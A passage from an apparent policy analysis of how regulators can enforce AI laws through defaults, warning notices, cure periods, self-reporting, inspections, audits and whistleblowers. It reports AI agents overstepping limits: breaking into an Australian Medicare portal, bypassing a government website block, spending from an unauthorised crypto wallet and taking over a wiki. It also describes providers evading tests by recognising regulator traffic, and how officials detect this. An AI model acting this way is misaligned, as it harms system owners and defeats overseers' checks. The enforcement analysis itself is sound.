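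Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever the two firms share the revenue, at least one weak rule of this kind backfires. The loss of safety is tiny in this example, but it grows as the model maker's share increases. A downstream rule can't backfire this way if it requires at least as much safety as the firms would provide anyway.

The model assumes that the app company knows the rule and obeys it. Suppose instead that the app company is careless, and the model maker has cut its spending because it expected compliance. The app company adds only its usual 0.25, so the product is half as safe as it would have been without a law. Downstream rules could therefore do the most damage in markets with many careless firms.

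Real model makers may keep investing because they care about their reputation or sell to customers in countries without such a rule. Safety is also not a single number that two firms can add to. Laufer writes in *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East) that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law. He argues that asking which single actor is best placed to prevent a harm misses how a rule for one firm changes what the others do. This is a fair challenge to Curl and Rozenshtein, who advise lawmakers to identify that actor. For the retouching app, his approach would require the AI model's developer to build in safeguards and the friends to keep them working.

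### What defaults can't do

Anyone who wants to switch off a default can get around it. A calculating evader may turn off a filter in a few minutes, and an out-of-reach offender can run a copy of an open-weight model with no filter and no record. But defaults can make deliberate violators easier to find. If a rule has 100 violators, 80 careless and 20 deliberate, and a default corrects 72 of the careless ones, the deliberate share of violators rises from 20 percent to 71 percent (20 of 28). The regulator can then focus on a much shorter list, though it still shouldn't assume that everyone on it acted on purpose.

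Defaults can also encourage box-ticking. If a template comes with suggested text about a model's limitations, many developers will leave it unchanged, and their models will all seem to have the same limitations. Microsoft and Google could count break-ins to see whether their settings worked, but a regulator that counts completed templates learns only that people filled them in. It would also need to test some of the products the templates describe.

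Defaults also give a few toolmakers a lot of power. If one company's filter wrongly blocks breast-cancer photographs, it blocks them at every clinic that uses it. A toolmaker's response to a legal order can affect all its customers too. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to restrict foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models from everyone, according to Fast Company Middle East. A regulator can limit this dependence by specifying what a default must achieve and letting any toolmaker decide how to achieve it. Small toolmakers would still need help, because proving that a filter works costs them about as much as it costs a large company.

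## Warnings, time to fix, and self-reporting

Good defaults won't reach every careless developer. Some built their apps before the toolmaker changed the setting, and others use tools that have no safe setting. The cheapest next step for a regulator is to send them a notice. The notice alerts careless developers to a rule they had missed. It also helps the regulator distinguish them from evaders, because people who broke the rule by accident are more likely to fix the problem once they hear about it.

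### What an ignored notice reveals

Suppose a regulator has a list of 1,600 apps that break a rule. Evaders run 15 percent of them and careless developers run the rest. The regulator sends everyone a notice, and 75 percent of the careless developers and 25 percent of the evaders fix their apps. A month later it writes again to those who haven't, and the same percentage of each remaining group fix theirs.

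| Apps still breaking the rule | Run by careless developers | Run by evaders | Evaders' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any notice | 1,360 | 240 | 15% |
| After one notice | 340 | 180 | 35% |
| After two notices | 85 | 135 | 61% |

The same calculation for a single developer who ignores one notice is:

chance of evasion = (0.15 × 0.75) / (0.15 × 0.75 + 0.85 × 0.25) ≈ 0.35

If the developer ignores a second notice, the regulator repeats the calculation with the new figure in place of 0.15, and the chance rises to 0.61.

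Two rounds of letters have cut the regulator's list from 1,600 apps to 220. Careless developers still run 85 of those, so ignoring two notices is a good reason for an inspection but not for a fine. The letters also made some evaders harder to identify, because 105 of them fixed their apps and now look like everyone else who did.

The second step assumes that a careless developer who ignored the first notice is as likely as anyone else to act on the next one. That is wrong for developers who never received the first. Suppose 136 of the careless developers never see either letter because of an old address or a strict spam filter. The number who don't act on the first notice is still 340, but after the second, 170 careless developers remain instead of 85, and the evaders' share is only 44 percent. The regulator should confirm that somebody received the notice, perhaps with a phone call or a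 registered letter, before it treats silence as a sign of evasion.

Notices do little about out-of-reach offenders, who seldom give a real address and risk nothing by ignoring a letter.

### An experiment with website owners

*Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (Maass, Stöver and colleagues, 2020) tested notices on German website owners who were breaking privacy law. The owners used Google Analytics, which tracks visitors, without turning on a feature that shortens each visitor's internet address before Google stores it. German data protection authorities consider the feature compulsory. The researchers scanned about 1.3 million German sites and found the problem on 12.7 percent of them.

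They chose 4,594 owners and assigned them at random to a control group, which heard nothing, or to one of 18 versions of a notice. The versions differed in three ways:

- **Medium:** an email or a paper letter.
- **Sender:** a private citizen, a university computer science group or a university law group.
- **Argument:** that the setting harmed visitors' privacy, that it broke the law, or that it broke the law and could lead to a fine.

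Every version pointed to a free website where owners could check whether they had fixed the problem. Owners who hadn't fixed it after a month got a reminder.

Two months after the first notice, 56.6 percent of the notified owners had fixed their sites, compared with 9.2 percent of the control group. Most of those who acted on the first notice did so within 7 to 10 days. Seven months after the study ended, only 3.5 percent of the sites that had become compliant were breaking the rule again.

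Before the reminder, 30 percent of owners who had received the privacy argument had fixed the problem, compared with 43 percent of those told that it was illegal and 50 percent of those also told about fines. Letters worked better than emails, and messages from the law group worked better than those from the computer scientists. By the end, the best combination of wording, medium and sender had reached 76.3 percent and the worst 33.9 percent. The explanation suggested by Maass and colleagues is that recipients ask themselves whether the sender could plausibly impose consequences. If so, a regulator should do at least as well as a university, provided that recipients believe the letter is real.

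The researchers mistakenly sent the reminder that mentioned fines to every owner who had received a letter from the law group, including those whose first letter had not mentioned fines. About 45 percent of the owners whose letters both mentioned fines then fixed their sites, compared with about 30 percent of those whose first letter had not. Some in the second group may have recognized the letterhead and stopped reading. This is weak evidence because there was no proper comparison group, but it suggests that a regulator should mention the legal consequences in its first letter.

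The owners' survey answers fit the picture of careless actors well. One in five hadn't known that their site used Google Analytics, and only 12.7 percent had known that the feature was off. Of the owners who complied, 36 percent simply removed the tool. Among 54 who had not fixed the problem and explained why, 22 said they were unaware of it, 20 said they didn't know how to fix it, and 12 said it wasn't a priority. More than 200 owners asked the researchers for help, and some offered their passwords so that the researchers could make the change.

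Maass and colleagues deliberately chose a violation that was easy to fix and that nobody had a reason to keep. Their figures therefore show how much notices can help careless actors comply, but almost nothing about evaders. Their success rate may also be unusually high. Remme, Volkamer and Herrmann, who later tested personalized notices on 119 German fitness and sports blogs, describe the results of earlier notice studies as often limited.

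Even with these figures, an ignored notice is weaker evidence of evasion than it was with the invented ones. Only 41 percent of owners fixed the problem before the reminder. If careless AI developers complied at the same rate, and 25 percent of evaders still complied, one ignored notice would raise the chance that a developer is an evader from 15 percent to just 18 percent. A well-written letter therefore helps the regulator by getting more violations fixed and by making an ignored notice stronger evidence of evasion. The second benefit shrinks if the letter also frightens evaders into complying, but their compliance is also good for the regulator.

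### Time to fix in Texas and Colorado

Unlike a notice from a university, a cure period sets a legal deadline for fixing the violation. Texas and Colorado both allow 60 days, but they differ in who qualifies.

Under the Texas Legislature's Act, the attorney general must tell the violator in writing which provisions he believes it has broken, and cannot sue for 60 days. After that, he still cannot sue if the violator has fixed the problem and given him a written statement that it has done so, documented how, and changed its internal policies to prevent a repeat. Every violator gets this chance, including a company that broke the law on purpose or has used a cure period before.

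The Colorado General Assembly gave its attorney general more discretion. He must send a notice first only if he thinks the violator can still cure the violation. He need not offer a cure period if he can demonstrate that the company broke the Act knowingly, or if it broke the Act repeatedly.

| | Texas | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets 60 days | Every violator | Violators who can still fix the problem, except that the attorney general may refuse knowing or repeat violators |
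| What the violator must do | Fix the problem, document the fix, change internal policies and confirm this in writing | Fix the problem |
| Penalty otherwise | $10,000 to $12,000 for each curable violation; $80,000 to $200,000 for each incurable one; $2,000 to $40,000 for each day a violation continues | Up to $20,000 for each violation |
| End date | None | 1 January 2030 |

The Colorado maximum comes from the National Law Review, a legal news site.

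Colorado's end date for the cure period makes sense if ignorance is most common when a law is new. By 2030 employers will have had three years to hear about the Act, and the attorney general can still choose to warn violators first. But legislators will have limited evidence when they decide whether to extend the cure period. From January 2028 the attorney general must report each year how many cure periods he offered and how many violators failed to fix the problem in time, which a regulator needs to know to judge what an ignored notice means. The reporting duty ends with the cure period, so there will be only two reports, and the first may contain very little if the pause in enforcement that xAI obtained lasts well into 2027.

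Sixty days is also a long time for some violations. Most of the German owners who acted on a first notice needed less than two weeks. An employer may reasonably need two months to start explaining its hiring software to applicants. But the friends with the retouching app could take it offline in an afternoon, and each day they wait, customers may use it to make fake nude images of more strangers.

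Some violations can't be cured. If a hospital rejected a nurse a year ago without explaining why, an explanation now won't give her a chance at the job, because somebody else has taken it. Colorado's attorney general decides whether a cure is possible. Texas makes its attorney general wait 60 days before suing in every case, although its penalties for incurable violations are much higher.

### The free first violation

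An unconditional cure period protects careless companies, but it also lets evaders break the rule once without a penalty. Suppose a company saves $10,000 a month by leaving out a safeguard, and the attorney general finds out after 18 months. The company takes the full 60 days to add the safeguard. It pays no fine and keeps the $200,000 it saved over those 20 months, which a competitor that complied from the beginning would have spent.

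The fine for a first violation that the company can cure is zero, so the expected penalty is zero too. A company that plans to fix the problem when the warning letter comes therefore does best by doing nothing until then, even if the maximum fine rises or regulators catch more violators.

Texas's written statement makes a second violation riskier, because a company that breaks its promise faces a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 for each breach. One penalty is small compared with savings of $200,000, but courts could count many breaches.

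Under Colorado's rule, an evader has to consider the chance that the attorney general can prove it knew, much as a European provider does when it deliberately misclassifies its system. Suppose an employer deliberately sends no explanations to 100 rejected applicants, and a court counts each omission as a separate violation, for a maximum penalty of $2 million. If the employer has a 5 percent chance of being caught and the attorney general could prove knowledge 30 percent of the time, the expected penalty is up to 0.05 × 0.3 × $2 million, or $30,000. That would deter the employer if sending the explanations cost $20,000.

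The notice makes it easy to prove knowledge the next time. An employer that fixes its explanations after a notice and drops them a year later can't claim that it didn't know about the duty. But the word "repeatedly" could also hurt careless companies. The Act's enforcement section leaves open whether one faulty email template that misled 100 applicants counts as one violation or 100. If it counts as 100, an honest employer could lose its cure period over one mistake.

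A legislature could also remove the free violation by giving every violator time to fix the problem but making them hand back what they saved. A careless company would lose only money it should have spent, and an evader would gain nothing by waiting. The savings are easy to calculate for an unpaid audit fee but much harder for a lawsuit that nobody filed.

### Rewarding people who report themselves

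A regulator has to find a violation before it can send a notice, so self-reporting would save a great deal of work. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed that regulators can encourage it without weakening deterrence by charging people who report themselves slightly less than the penalty they would expect if they kept quiet.

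Suppose the fine is $100,000 and the chance of punishment is 20 percent, so a violator expects to lose $20,000. If the regulator offers a fine of $19,000 to anyone who reports their own violation before being caught, violators who care only about money will take it. The offer barely encourages anyone to break the rule, because a violation costs almost as much as before, but the regulator no longer has to investigate the people who have confessed. Robert Innes added in *Remediation and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement* (1999) that violators who come forward can also clean up the harm early, when it might otherwise grow.

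The argument has limits for all three groups. Careless actors can't report a violation they haven't noticed, so the regulator needs to reward looking for violations as well as reporting them. Evaders will accept the offer only if the threat of punishment is strong enough. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a $100,000 penalty is an expected penalty of $100, which wouldn't cover an hour of a lawyer's time to write the confession. Out-of-reach offenders face even less risk and have no reason to report. And if the regulator forgives reporters completely, an evader can break the rule for years and confess when it hears that inspectors are coming, so its first violation again goes unpunished.

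### Aviation and pollution

In 2015 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, adopted a policy it now calls its Compliance Program. If a mechanic misreads a manual or an airline's procedure is confusing, FAA staff can settle the matter with a conversation, training or a better procedure, without a penalty. The policy excludes intentional and reckless conduct, and people who refuse to fix a problem or keep repeating it can also expect formal enforcement. The FAA thus sorts violators by state of mind and by how they respond, much as a regulator does with notices.

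Pilots can also report their own mistakes to a system that NASA runs for the FAA. NASA removes the names before it shares the reports. A pilot who files within ten days of an inadvertent violation can generally avoid the penalty, unless there was a crime or an accident. Because the people who read the report have no power to punish, a pilot has little reason to leave out embarrassing details.

It is less clear how well the Compliance Program works. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, reported in *Aviation Safety* (2020) that the FAA had not evaluated whether the program was meeting its goals. Aviation is also a favorable place to try such a program, because pilots and airlines need licenses, so the FAA knows who they are, and pilots' mistakes put their own lives at risk. An AI company usually doesn't share the danger its mistakes create.

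Under its Audit Policy, which dates from 1995, the EPA can waive the punitive part of a company's penalty if the company finds its own violation, tells the agency within 21 days and normally corrects it within 60. If the company found the violation by chance instead of through a systematic search, the reduction is 75 percent. The agency can still recover what the company saved by breaking the rule. It refuses the reduction to companies that repeat a violation, that caused serious harm, or that came forward only after the government already suspected them. These conditions block most of the ways an evader could use the policy to break the rules at no cost.

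Researchers disagree about what the Audit Policy achieved. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared the violations that companies disclosed with those the EPA found itself. The disclosed violations were typically minor, and more often concerned paperwork than emissions. Companies may have been disclosing minor violations and hiding serious ones, or careful companies may have had only minor ones to disclose.

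Michael Toffel and Jodi Short reached a more favorable conclusion in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011). Facilities that disclosed violations later complied better and improved their environmental performance, and regulators inspected them less. The improvement suggests that disclosure wasn't just a way to avoid inspections. But the facilities chose to disclose, so some may have been about to improve anyway. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement, as Kaplow and Shavell's theory predicts. A regulator therefore can't replace inspections with an amnesty.

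Under Texas's AI law, a company is not liable for a violation it discovers through its own testing, including tests that imitate an attacker, or through feedback from others. This encourages companies to test, which is valuable. But unlike the EPA, Texas does not require the company to report what it found, and the clause contains no explicit duty to fix it. A court might well read such a duty into the clause. Until one does, an evader could run a test to secure the defense.

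### OpenAI's late notice to Australia

In 2026 AI companies began to disclose unauthorized actions by their own AI agents. The most consequential delay concerned a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending, and on 19 June the agent broke into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI told the government it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

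| Period | What was happening | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | OpenAI had not yet recorded the breach | Up to 54 |
| 12 August to 10 September | OpenAI had recorded it but had not told Australia | 29 |
| 10 to 19 September | The warning was on its way from a public inbox to the prime minister's office | 9 |

Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, was angry about the delay. The three delays had different causes and need different remedies. OpenAI found the breach only when it went back through records of billions of agent runs, so better monitoring would have shortened the longest delay. Penalizing companies for discovering breaches late could discourage them from looking.

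The 29 days are harder to excuse. OpenAI may have spent some of that time checking what the agent had done, but Services Australia, which runs the portal, could have started closing the hole while OpenAI investigated. A legal deadline would help most here. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the code gives companies five days from becoming aware of a serious cybersecurity breach to report it, and fifteen days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. If a five-day limit had applied to this breach, Australia would have heard by 17 August. But reports under the code go to European authorities, so the public and victims outside Europe might not receive them.

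California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Most of the law's definition of such an incident involves death, injury or catastrophe, so it probably wouldn't cover a break-in at a statistics portal.

Australia was responsible for the last nine days. OpenAI had emailed a public address for cybersecurity tips, and staff noticed the message about a day and a half later, in a daily check. They did not confirm the problem until 15 September. New York City's hotline had lost complaints about hiring tools in much the same way. A government that wants companies to report themselves needs a monitored address and staff who know whom to call.

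### What companies choose to disclose

OpenAI published the Medicare case on a page it set up after its agents hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, in July. By mid-October the page listed 19 incidents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that most had happened in May or June, but that OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later. In one, an agent bypassed a block on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, an agent made a purchase with cryptocurrency from a wallet its testers had not given it, and OpenAI didn't find the purchase until September, almost three months later.

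These disclosures were more candid than the law required, and they named faults in OpenAI's own controls. Their timing also fits Short and Toffel's finding, since the page appeared after a public scandal. Earlier in the year, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki, and the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks, according to Nolan (2026). OpenAI said the episode had looked like a research finding, whereas the Hugging Face hack had security consequences for somebody else. That distinction may be honest, but under a policy like the EPA's, a confirmation that follows a news report would earn no discount.

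*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a procedure that OpenAI introduced in September for disclosing future incidents. Any employee can flag a suspected incident, and can appeal to senior leaders if colleagues decide against publishing it. OpenAI promises to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, which usually involve third parties, take longer and have no fixed deadline.

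A company may have good reasons to delay publication in those cases, such as giving the victim time to repair a weakness before attackers read about it. But in the same cases, somebody outside the company urgently needs to know. Legal rules could set a short deadline for telling the victim and a longer one for telling the public. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the industry has no common framework with explicit disclosure standards, and hoped that the company's procedure would inform future rules.

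Until such rules exist, counts of incidents mostly measure how much each company reveals. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's published reports on its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. This difference doesn't show that Anthropic's agents misbehaved seven times as often. METR warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves. Companies also gave METR two incidents anonymously, which is similar to how pilots report to NASA. A regulator that wanted more of these reports could promise not to base fines on them, as long as the company had neither intended the violation nor ignored an earlier warning about it.

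## Choosing whom to inspect and finding what is hidden

Companies report their own violations more readily when they expect an inspection, but regulators can inspect very few companies. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, and its state partners visit less than 1 percent of the workplaces they oversee, according to The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*. A regulator can choose companies to inspect at random or target those that look most suspicious.

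Take a city where 10,000 employers use hiring software and officials can inspect 500 of them a year. Complaints and other warning signs point to 1,000 employers, and 40 percent of those are breaking the law. Among the other 9,000, 10 percent are. The city therefore has 1,300 violators, or 13 percent of employers, though the officials don't know that. If every inspection detects any violation, they can expect these results:

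| Targeted inspections | Random inspections | Violators found | Estimate of the overall violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 200 | None |
| 400 | 100 | 173 | 13 percent, give or take 7 points |
| 250 | 250 | 133 | 13 percent, give or take 4 points |
| 0 | 500 | 65 | 13 percent, give or take 3 points |

Targeting finds three times as many violators as random selection. But 900 of the 1,300 violators show no warning signs, so a city that only targets will never visit them. An evader who learns the signs can avoid showing them and break the law without being inspected. If officials assumed that the 40 percent violation rate they found through targeting applied to everyone, they would think the city had 4,000 violators instead of 1,300.

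If the city moves 100 inspections to random selection, it catches 27 fewer violators, but it gets a rough estimate of how common violations are, and every employer faces at least a 1 percent chance of a visit. That seems worthwhile for a new AI law, when officials know little about who is breaking it. Neither method helps catch out-of-reach offenders, because they aren't on any list that inspectors could draw from.

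### What an inspection changes

Choosing whom to inspect matters only if inspections work. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces in dangerous industries that California's safety agency chose at random for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell 9.4 percent more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell 26 percent more. The true effect on injury rates could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 18 percent. There was no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close.

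The agency chose the inspected firms at random, but the researchers had to pick the comparison firms themselves because they didn't have the list the agency chose from. The Department of Labor therefore rates the evidence as moderate in its review, which has the same title as the study. It notes that the two groups had similar injury records before the inspections, so the inspections probably caused at least part of the improvement.

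OSHA used to survey between 60,000 and 80,000 workplaces a year about their injuries and put the roughly 3,500 with the highest rates on a priority list. Local offices could seldom visit every workplace on their part of the list, so software randomly chose which ones they would inspect. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), a later study that had the full lists, found that each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9 percent.

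They then used machine learning to estimate how many injuries OSHA could have prevented with the same number of inspections. Sending inspectors to the workplaces where a visit was likely to prevent the most injuries would have prevented up to twice as many as OSHA's own method, which relied on past injury rates. Sending them to the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have done nearly as well. A factory with a bad record may have already fixed its problems, and a dangerous one may ignore the inspector.

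An AI regulator should be careful about copying the idea of inspecting wherever a visit helps most. Careless firms are likely to change the most after an inspection, because they fix problems they hadn't noticed. A regulator that chose firms only on this basis would gradually stop inspecting deliberate violators, who would notice that they were being left alone.

### Threats that nobody hears

OSHA's program seems to have had no effect on workplaces that it didn't visit. A workplace just above the cutoff for the priority list was 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected, that year or the next, than one just below it. In their appendix, Johnson and colleagues found that, among workplaces that weren't inspected, those above the cutoff had no fewer injuries afterwards than those below it. One likely reason is that OSHA didn't tell workplaces they were on the list until an inspector arrived.

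In an experiment with more than 40,000 taxpayers, Danish tax officials audited a randomly chosen half, and the next year sent some people in both groups a letter warning of a possible audit. Both the audits and the letters led people to report more income, and the letters had a larger effect when they stated a higher chance of an audit (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, 2010).

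A letter that only repeats a duty may do much less. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers sent some factories letters reminding them to meet pollution limits. *Supplement to “The Value of Regulatory Discretion”* (2018) reports that the letters had no significant effect on pollution. Cutting pollution costs far more than changing a number on a tax form, so wording may not explain the whole difference. Still, a city that plans to inspect one in ten employers that use hiring software would do well to tell them so.

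### Gaming the targets

Companies have a reason to report better numbers if they know that bad ones lead to inspections. Johnson and colleagues looked in OSHA's data for a cluster of injury rates just under the inspection cutoff, which would have suggested that employers were understating them, and found none. The cutoff was hard to target because OSHA changed it most years and applied it to injury rates from two years earlier. OSHA also checked a random sample of employers' figures against their injury logs and imposed large fines for false figures.

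Employers could still have reported far too few injuries and stayed well below the cutoff. A post for the Center for Progressive Reform, a group that favors stronger regulation, argues that targeting by injury rate sends inspectors to many "sheep in wolves' clothing", firms that comply fully despite high rates. It also misses firms whose rates are low because their reports are wrong. As a partial remedy, OSHA added to the list each year some workplaces that had ignored the survey or reported suspiciously few injuries.

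AI regulators will need something similar once they start collecting incident reports. A regulator that inspected the companies with the most reported incidents would punish the candid ones and discourage the rest from reporting. Regulators should also inspect some developers that have many users and no reported incidents.

### What inspectors already know

Random inspections can waste the knowledge of experienced officials. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with 960 factories, run with Gujarat's pollution regulator. The experiment doubled the inspection rate for half of the factories, and the regulator had to assign the extra visits at random. The officials who decided on penalties didn't know which factories were in which group.

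The factories with extra inspections complied only slightly more. The random visits turned up fewer extreme polluters than the visits officials chose. When officials chose, they visited half of the factories less than once a year and might visit those they expected to be dirtiest ten times. Using a mathematical model, Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by officials cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

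This is a good argument for targeting, but it depends on officials knowing the factories. Even in Gujarat their information was poor, and the study concludes that better monitoring would reduce pollution. An AI regulator in its first year knows far less about its companies, so it should start by choosing a larger share of its inspections at random and shift toward targeting as it learns. It should keep some random inspections permanently, partly because officials who choose which companies to visit can use that power to spare some of them.

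### Who pays the auditor

Many regulators leave part of the checking to private auditors. In Gujarat, the most polluting factories had to hire one every year. To keep auditors honest, the state barred them from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to do audits. But the factory chose and paid the auditor. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

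Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 factories over two years. For about half, chosen at random, they changed four things:

- **Choice:** the researchers assigned the auditor at random, and the factory had to accept.
- **Payment:** a central pool paid a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the auditor found.
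- **Checks:** engineering colleges repeated 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks, without warning.
- **Bonus:** in the second year, the most accurate auditors earned 52,500 rupees and the least accurate 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 percent of the readings falsely showed a factory meeting the limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Under the new system, false passes fell by 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly when the factory wasn't paying them. The factories then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely readings normally vary, and the dirtiest cut the most. The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so the trial can't show which mattered most.

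New York's hiring law resembles the old system in that the employer or software vendor may still pay the auditor, although the rules bar the auditor from holding a financial interest in either. Gerchick and colleagues found some results that seem to result from this arrangement. At least one audit used randomly generated applicant scores, and another used test data in which every group had the same selection rate. One auditor gave tools a "pass" even when most applicants' race or sex was missing from the data, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

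Even so, auditors found an impact ratio below 0.8, the usual warning sign of discrimination, for at least one group in 53 percent of the audits. Nobody knows how accurate the other audits were, because nobody repeated them the way the colleges repeated audits in Gujarat.

The city could run such a check fairly cheaply. It could charge each employer a standard fee, assign the auditor at random, and have another auditor recalculate one audit in five from the same records. That would be easier than rechecking pollution, which may have changed by the time the second team arrives. But if an employer hands over doctored records, both auditors will get the same wrong answer, so the second auditor should sometimes collect the records directly from the software vendor.

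Independent auditors would not solve New York's larger problem of employers that publish nothing. In Gujarat, about 70 percent of the factories submitted an audit, and the reform made no clear difference to that figure. A regulator needs some other way to find companies that don't report.

### Records from someone else

The Danish audits suggest looking hardest at income that no third party reports. Third parties are people or firms with no stake in hiding the income, such as employers and banks. People evaded tax on 0.3 percent of the income that third parties reported and on 37 percent of the rest. Third parties reported 95 percent of all income, so overall evasion was only about 2 percent (0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 37). NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010) concludes that low evasion in rich countries owes more to third-party reporting than to any moral reluctance to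 cheat. The true gap between the two kinds of income may be wider, because auditors probably miss some cash that nobody else recorded.

Most AI laws rely on what companies report about themselves, which puts them in the position of the Danish taxpayers with the 37 percent. But other businesses often hold a record of the same facts:

| What a company tells the regulator | Who has an independent record | Weakness of the record |
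|---|---|---|
| "We don't use software to score applicants" | The vendor, which knows its customers and their settings | Can't show how much managers rely on the score |
| "We trained this model with modest computing power" | The cloud company that billed for the computing | Doesn't exist if the developer owns its chips |
| "Our system is not for hiring" | Customers who bought it for hiring | Customers may like the product and stay quiet |
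| "Our agents have caused no serious incident" | Owners of the websites and systems the agents visited | May not know whose agent it was |

The vendor's record would help New York most. If every vendor had to give the city a yearly list of local customers that had turned on automatic scoring, officials could compare it with the published audits to find employers to question. They would no longer have to wait for complaints, as the state Comptroller found them doing. Vendors would dislike reporting their own customers, but if all of them had to do it, none would lose business to a competitor that didn't report. A careless employer would probably get a letter before it had broken the law for long.

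The cloud company's record would help in Europe, where providers must themselves report when training a general-purpose model takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Above that threshold, the AI Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, one large enough to affect the whole EU market. The Act already lets another group of outsiders, companies that build on a general-purpose model, complain to the Commission if the model's provider breaks the rules.

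*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a national register of the most advanced models. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, how large a model is, what data and computing power went into it, how they tested it, and what risks they know about. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered and could face penalties if they didn't, much as employers must check that a new hire is allowed to work. The government could also stop sales of a model quickly by suspending its registration.

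The buyers' checks would be good at exposing a developer who never registered, including a foreign one. They would not show whether a developer's account of its tests was true, because developers would still report that themselves. The government would have to verify it in other ways, such as comparing the stated computing power with cloud bills or running its own tests.

### When the product recognizes the test

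Testing can fail when a violator can tell that a test is under way. Volkswagen exploited this weakness for years by selling diesel cars with software that could recognize an official emissions test. According to the EPA's September 2015 notice of violation, the software checked such things as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. It ran the pollution controls fully during a test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

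Researchers at West Virginia University exposed this by driving diesel cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. Testing more cars in the laboratory would not have exposed it, since every one would have passed. Two of the three cars the researchers drove, both Volkswagens, far exceeded the emissions limits. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a repair that didn't bring their emissions within the limits. It admitted cheating only after California's regulators repeated the road tests and American authorities refused to approve its models for the following year.

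An AI provider could do much the same if it knew which requests came from a regulator, by sending them to a more cautious version of its model. Officials can check for this in much the same way, by putting the same questions to the model through the account the provider gave them and through an ordinary customer's account. If the model gives 5 forbidden answers out of 500 on the official account and 30 out of 500 on the ordinary one, chance alone would very rarely produce so large a difference.

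Two tests of the same system can give different results even if the provider isn't deliberately hiding anything. The provider may have updated the model between the tests, or may run different versions in different countries. A careless provider can also pass a test it should fail. For example, if two friends with a retouching app adjusted their filter until it blocked every picture in a published set of test images, it might still miss new ones. Officials should therefore keep some of their test material secret and replace it regularly.

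### People on the inside

Some people at Volkswagen knew about the software long before the researchers did. According to the statement of facts the company accepted when it pleaded guilty in 2017, engineers objected to the software in 2006, and a supervisor told them in effect not to get caught. In August 2015 an employee disobeyed his superiors and told California's regulators that the cars behaved differently during tests. If one of the engineers had gone to a regulator in 2006, most of those cars might never have reached the road with the software.

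Whistleblower laws try to make reporting less dangerous. California's SB 53 forbids developers of the most powerful models to retaliate against employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell the person who made a report what happens to it. These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer elsewhere in the company would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The EU's AI Act extends the 2019 whistleblower directive, which also protects contractors and former staff, to reports of violations of the Act. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an anonymous channel for such reports.

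Insiders can supply proof of what a company knew, which is the evidence regulators find hardest to get. If staff could safely report the Colorado employer that deliberately sent no explanations to 100 applicants, its chance of being caught might rise from 5 to 15 percent. The attorney general's chance of proving that it knew might also rise, from 30 to 60 percent. The employer's maximum expected penalty would then rise from $30,000 to $180,000.

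The protections help much less with careless violations, which nobody in the company has noticed, and not at all with a firm that has no employees, like the two friends' app. Some reports will come from people who are mistaken or bear a grudge, so a regulator should treat a report as a reason to inspect, not as proof.

### What the Commission can demand

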